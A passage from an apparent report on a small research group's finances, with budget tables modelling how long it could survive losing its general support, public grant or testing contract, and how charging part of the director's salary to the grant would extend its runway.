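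|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | €8,000 | | | €8,000 |
| Operations manager | €5,000 | | | €5,000 |
| Two project researchers | | €14,000 | | €14,000 |
| Researcher on the contract | €1,000 | | €6,000 | €7,000 |
| Rent, insurance and accounts | €4,000 | €2,000 | | €6,000 |
| Total | €18,000 | €16,000 | €6,000 | €40,000 |

The public funder pays two months in arrears, so it always owes the group €32,000. The group also has €80,000 of unrestricted savings. Suppose one source stops without warning.

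| Source lost | Monthly shortfall | Cash available | Time left with no cuts | What cuts could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing contract | €6,000 | €80,000 | 13 months | balance the budget with four staff |
| Public grant | €16,000 | €112,000, once the arrears arrive | 7 months | three staff for more than three years |
| General support | €18,000 | €80,000 | just over 4 months | almost nothing |

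If the group lost the contract, it could keep all its staff for a year. Losing the public grant would be painful, but the work it pays for would also end. If the two project researchers left after two months' notice, the shortfall would drop to €2,000 a month.

General support is only €2,000 a month larger than the public grant, yet losing it would probably close the group. It pays for the director, the operations manager and most of the rent, all of which the group needs to carry out its other two agreements. Dismissing the third researcher would save €7,000 a month but end the €6,000 contract. To afford two months' notice for everyone, the director would have to decide within about ten weeks. Even at its usual speed, Coefficient would take about that long from starting an investigation to paying a grant.

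The group could improve its chances by including part of the director's salary in the public grant's budget. If the director spends three-eighths of their time on the project and can document it, the grant could pay €3,000 of their salary each month. Allowing for payment in arrears, the group would save €30,000 over the first year. If it then lost its general support, it would have €110,000 to cover a shortfall of €15,000 a month, giving it more than seven months to find another funder.
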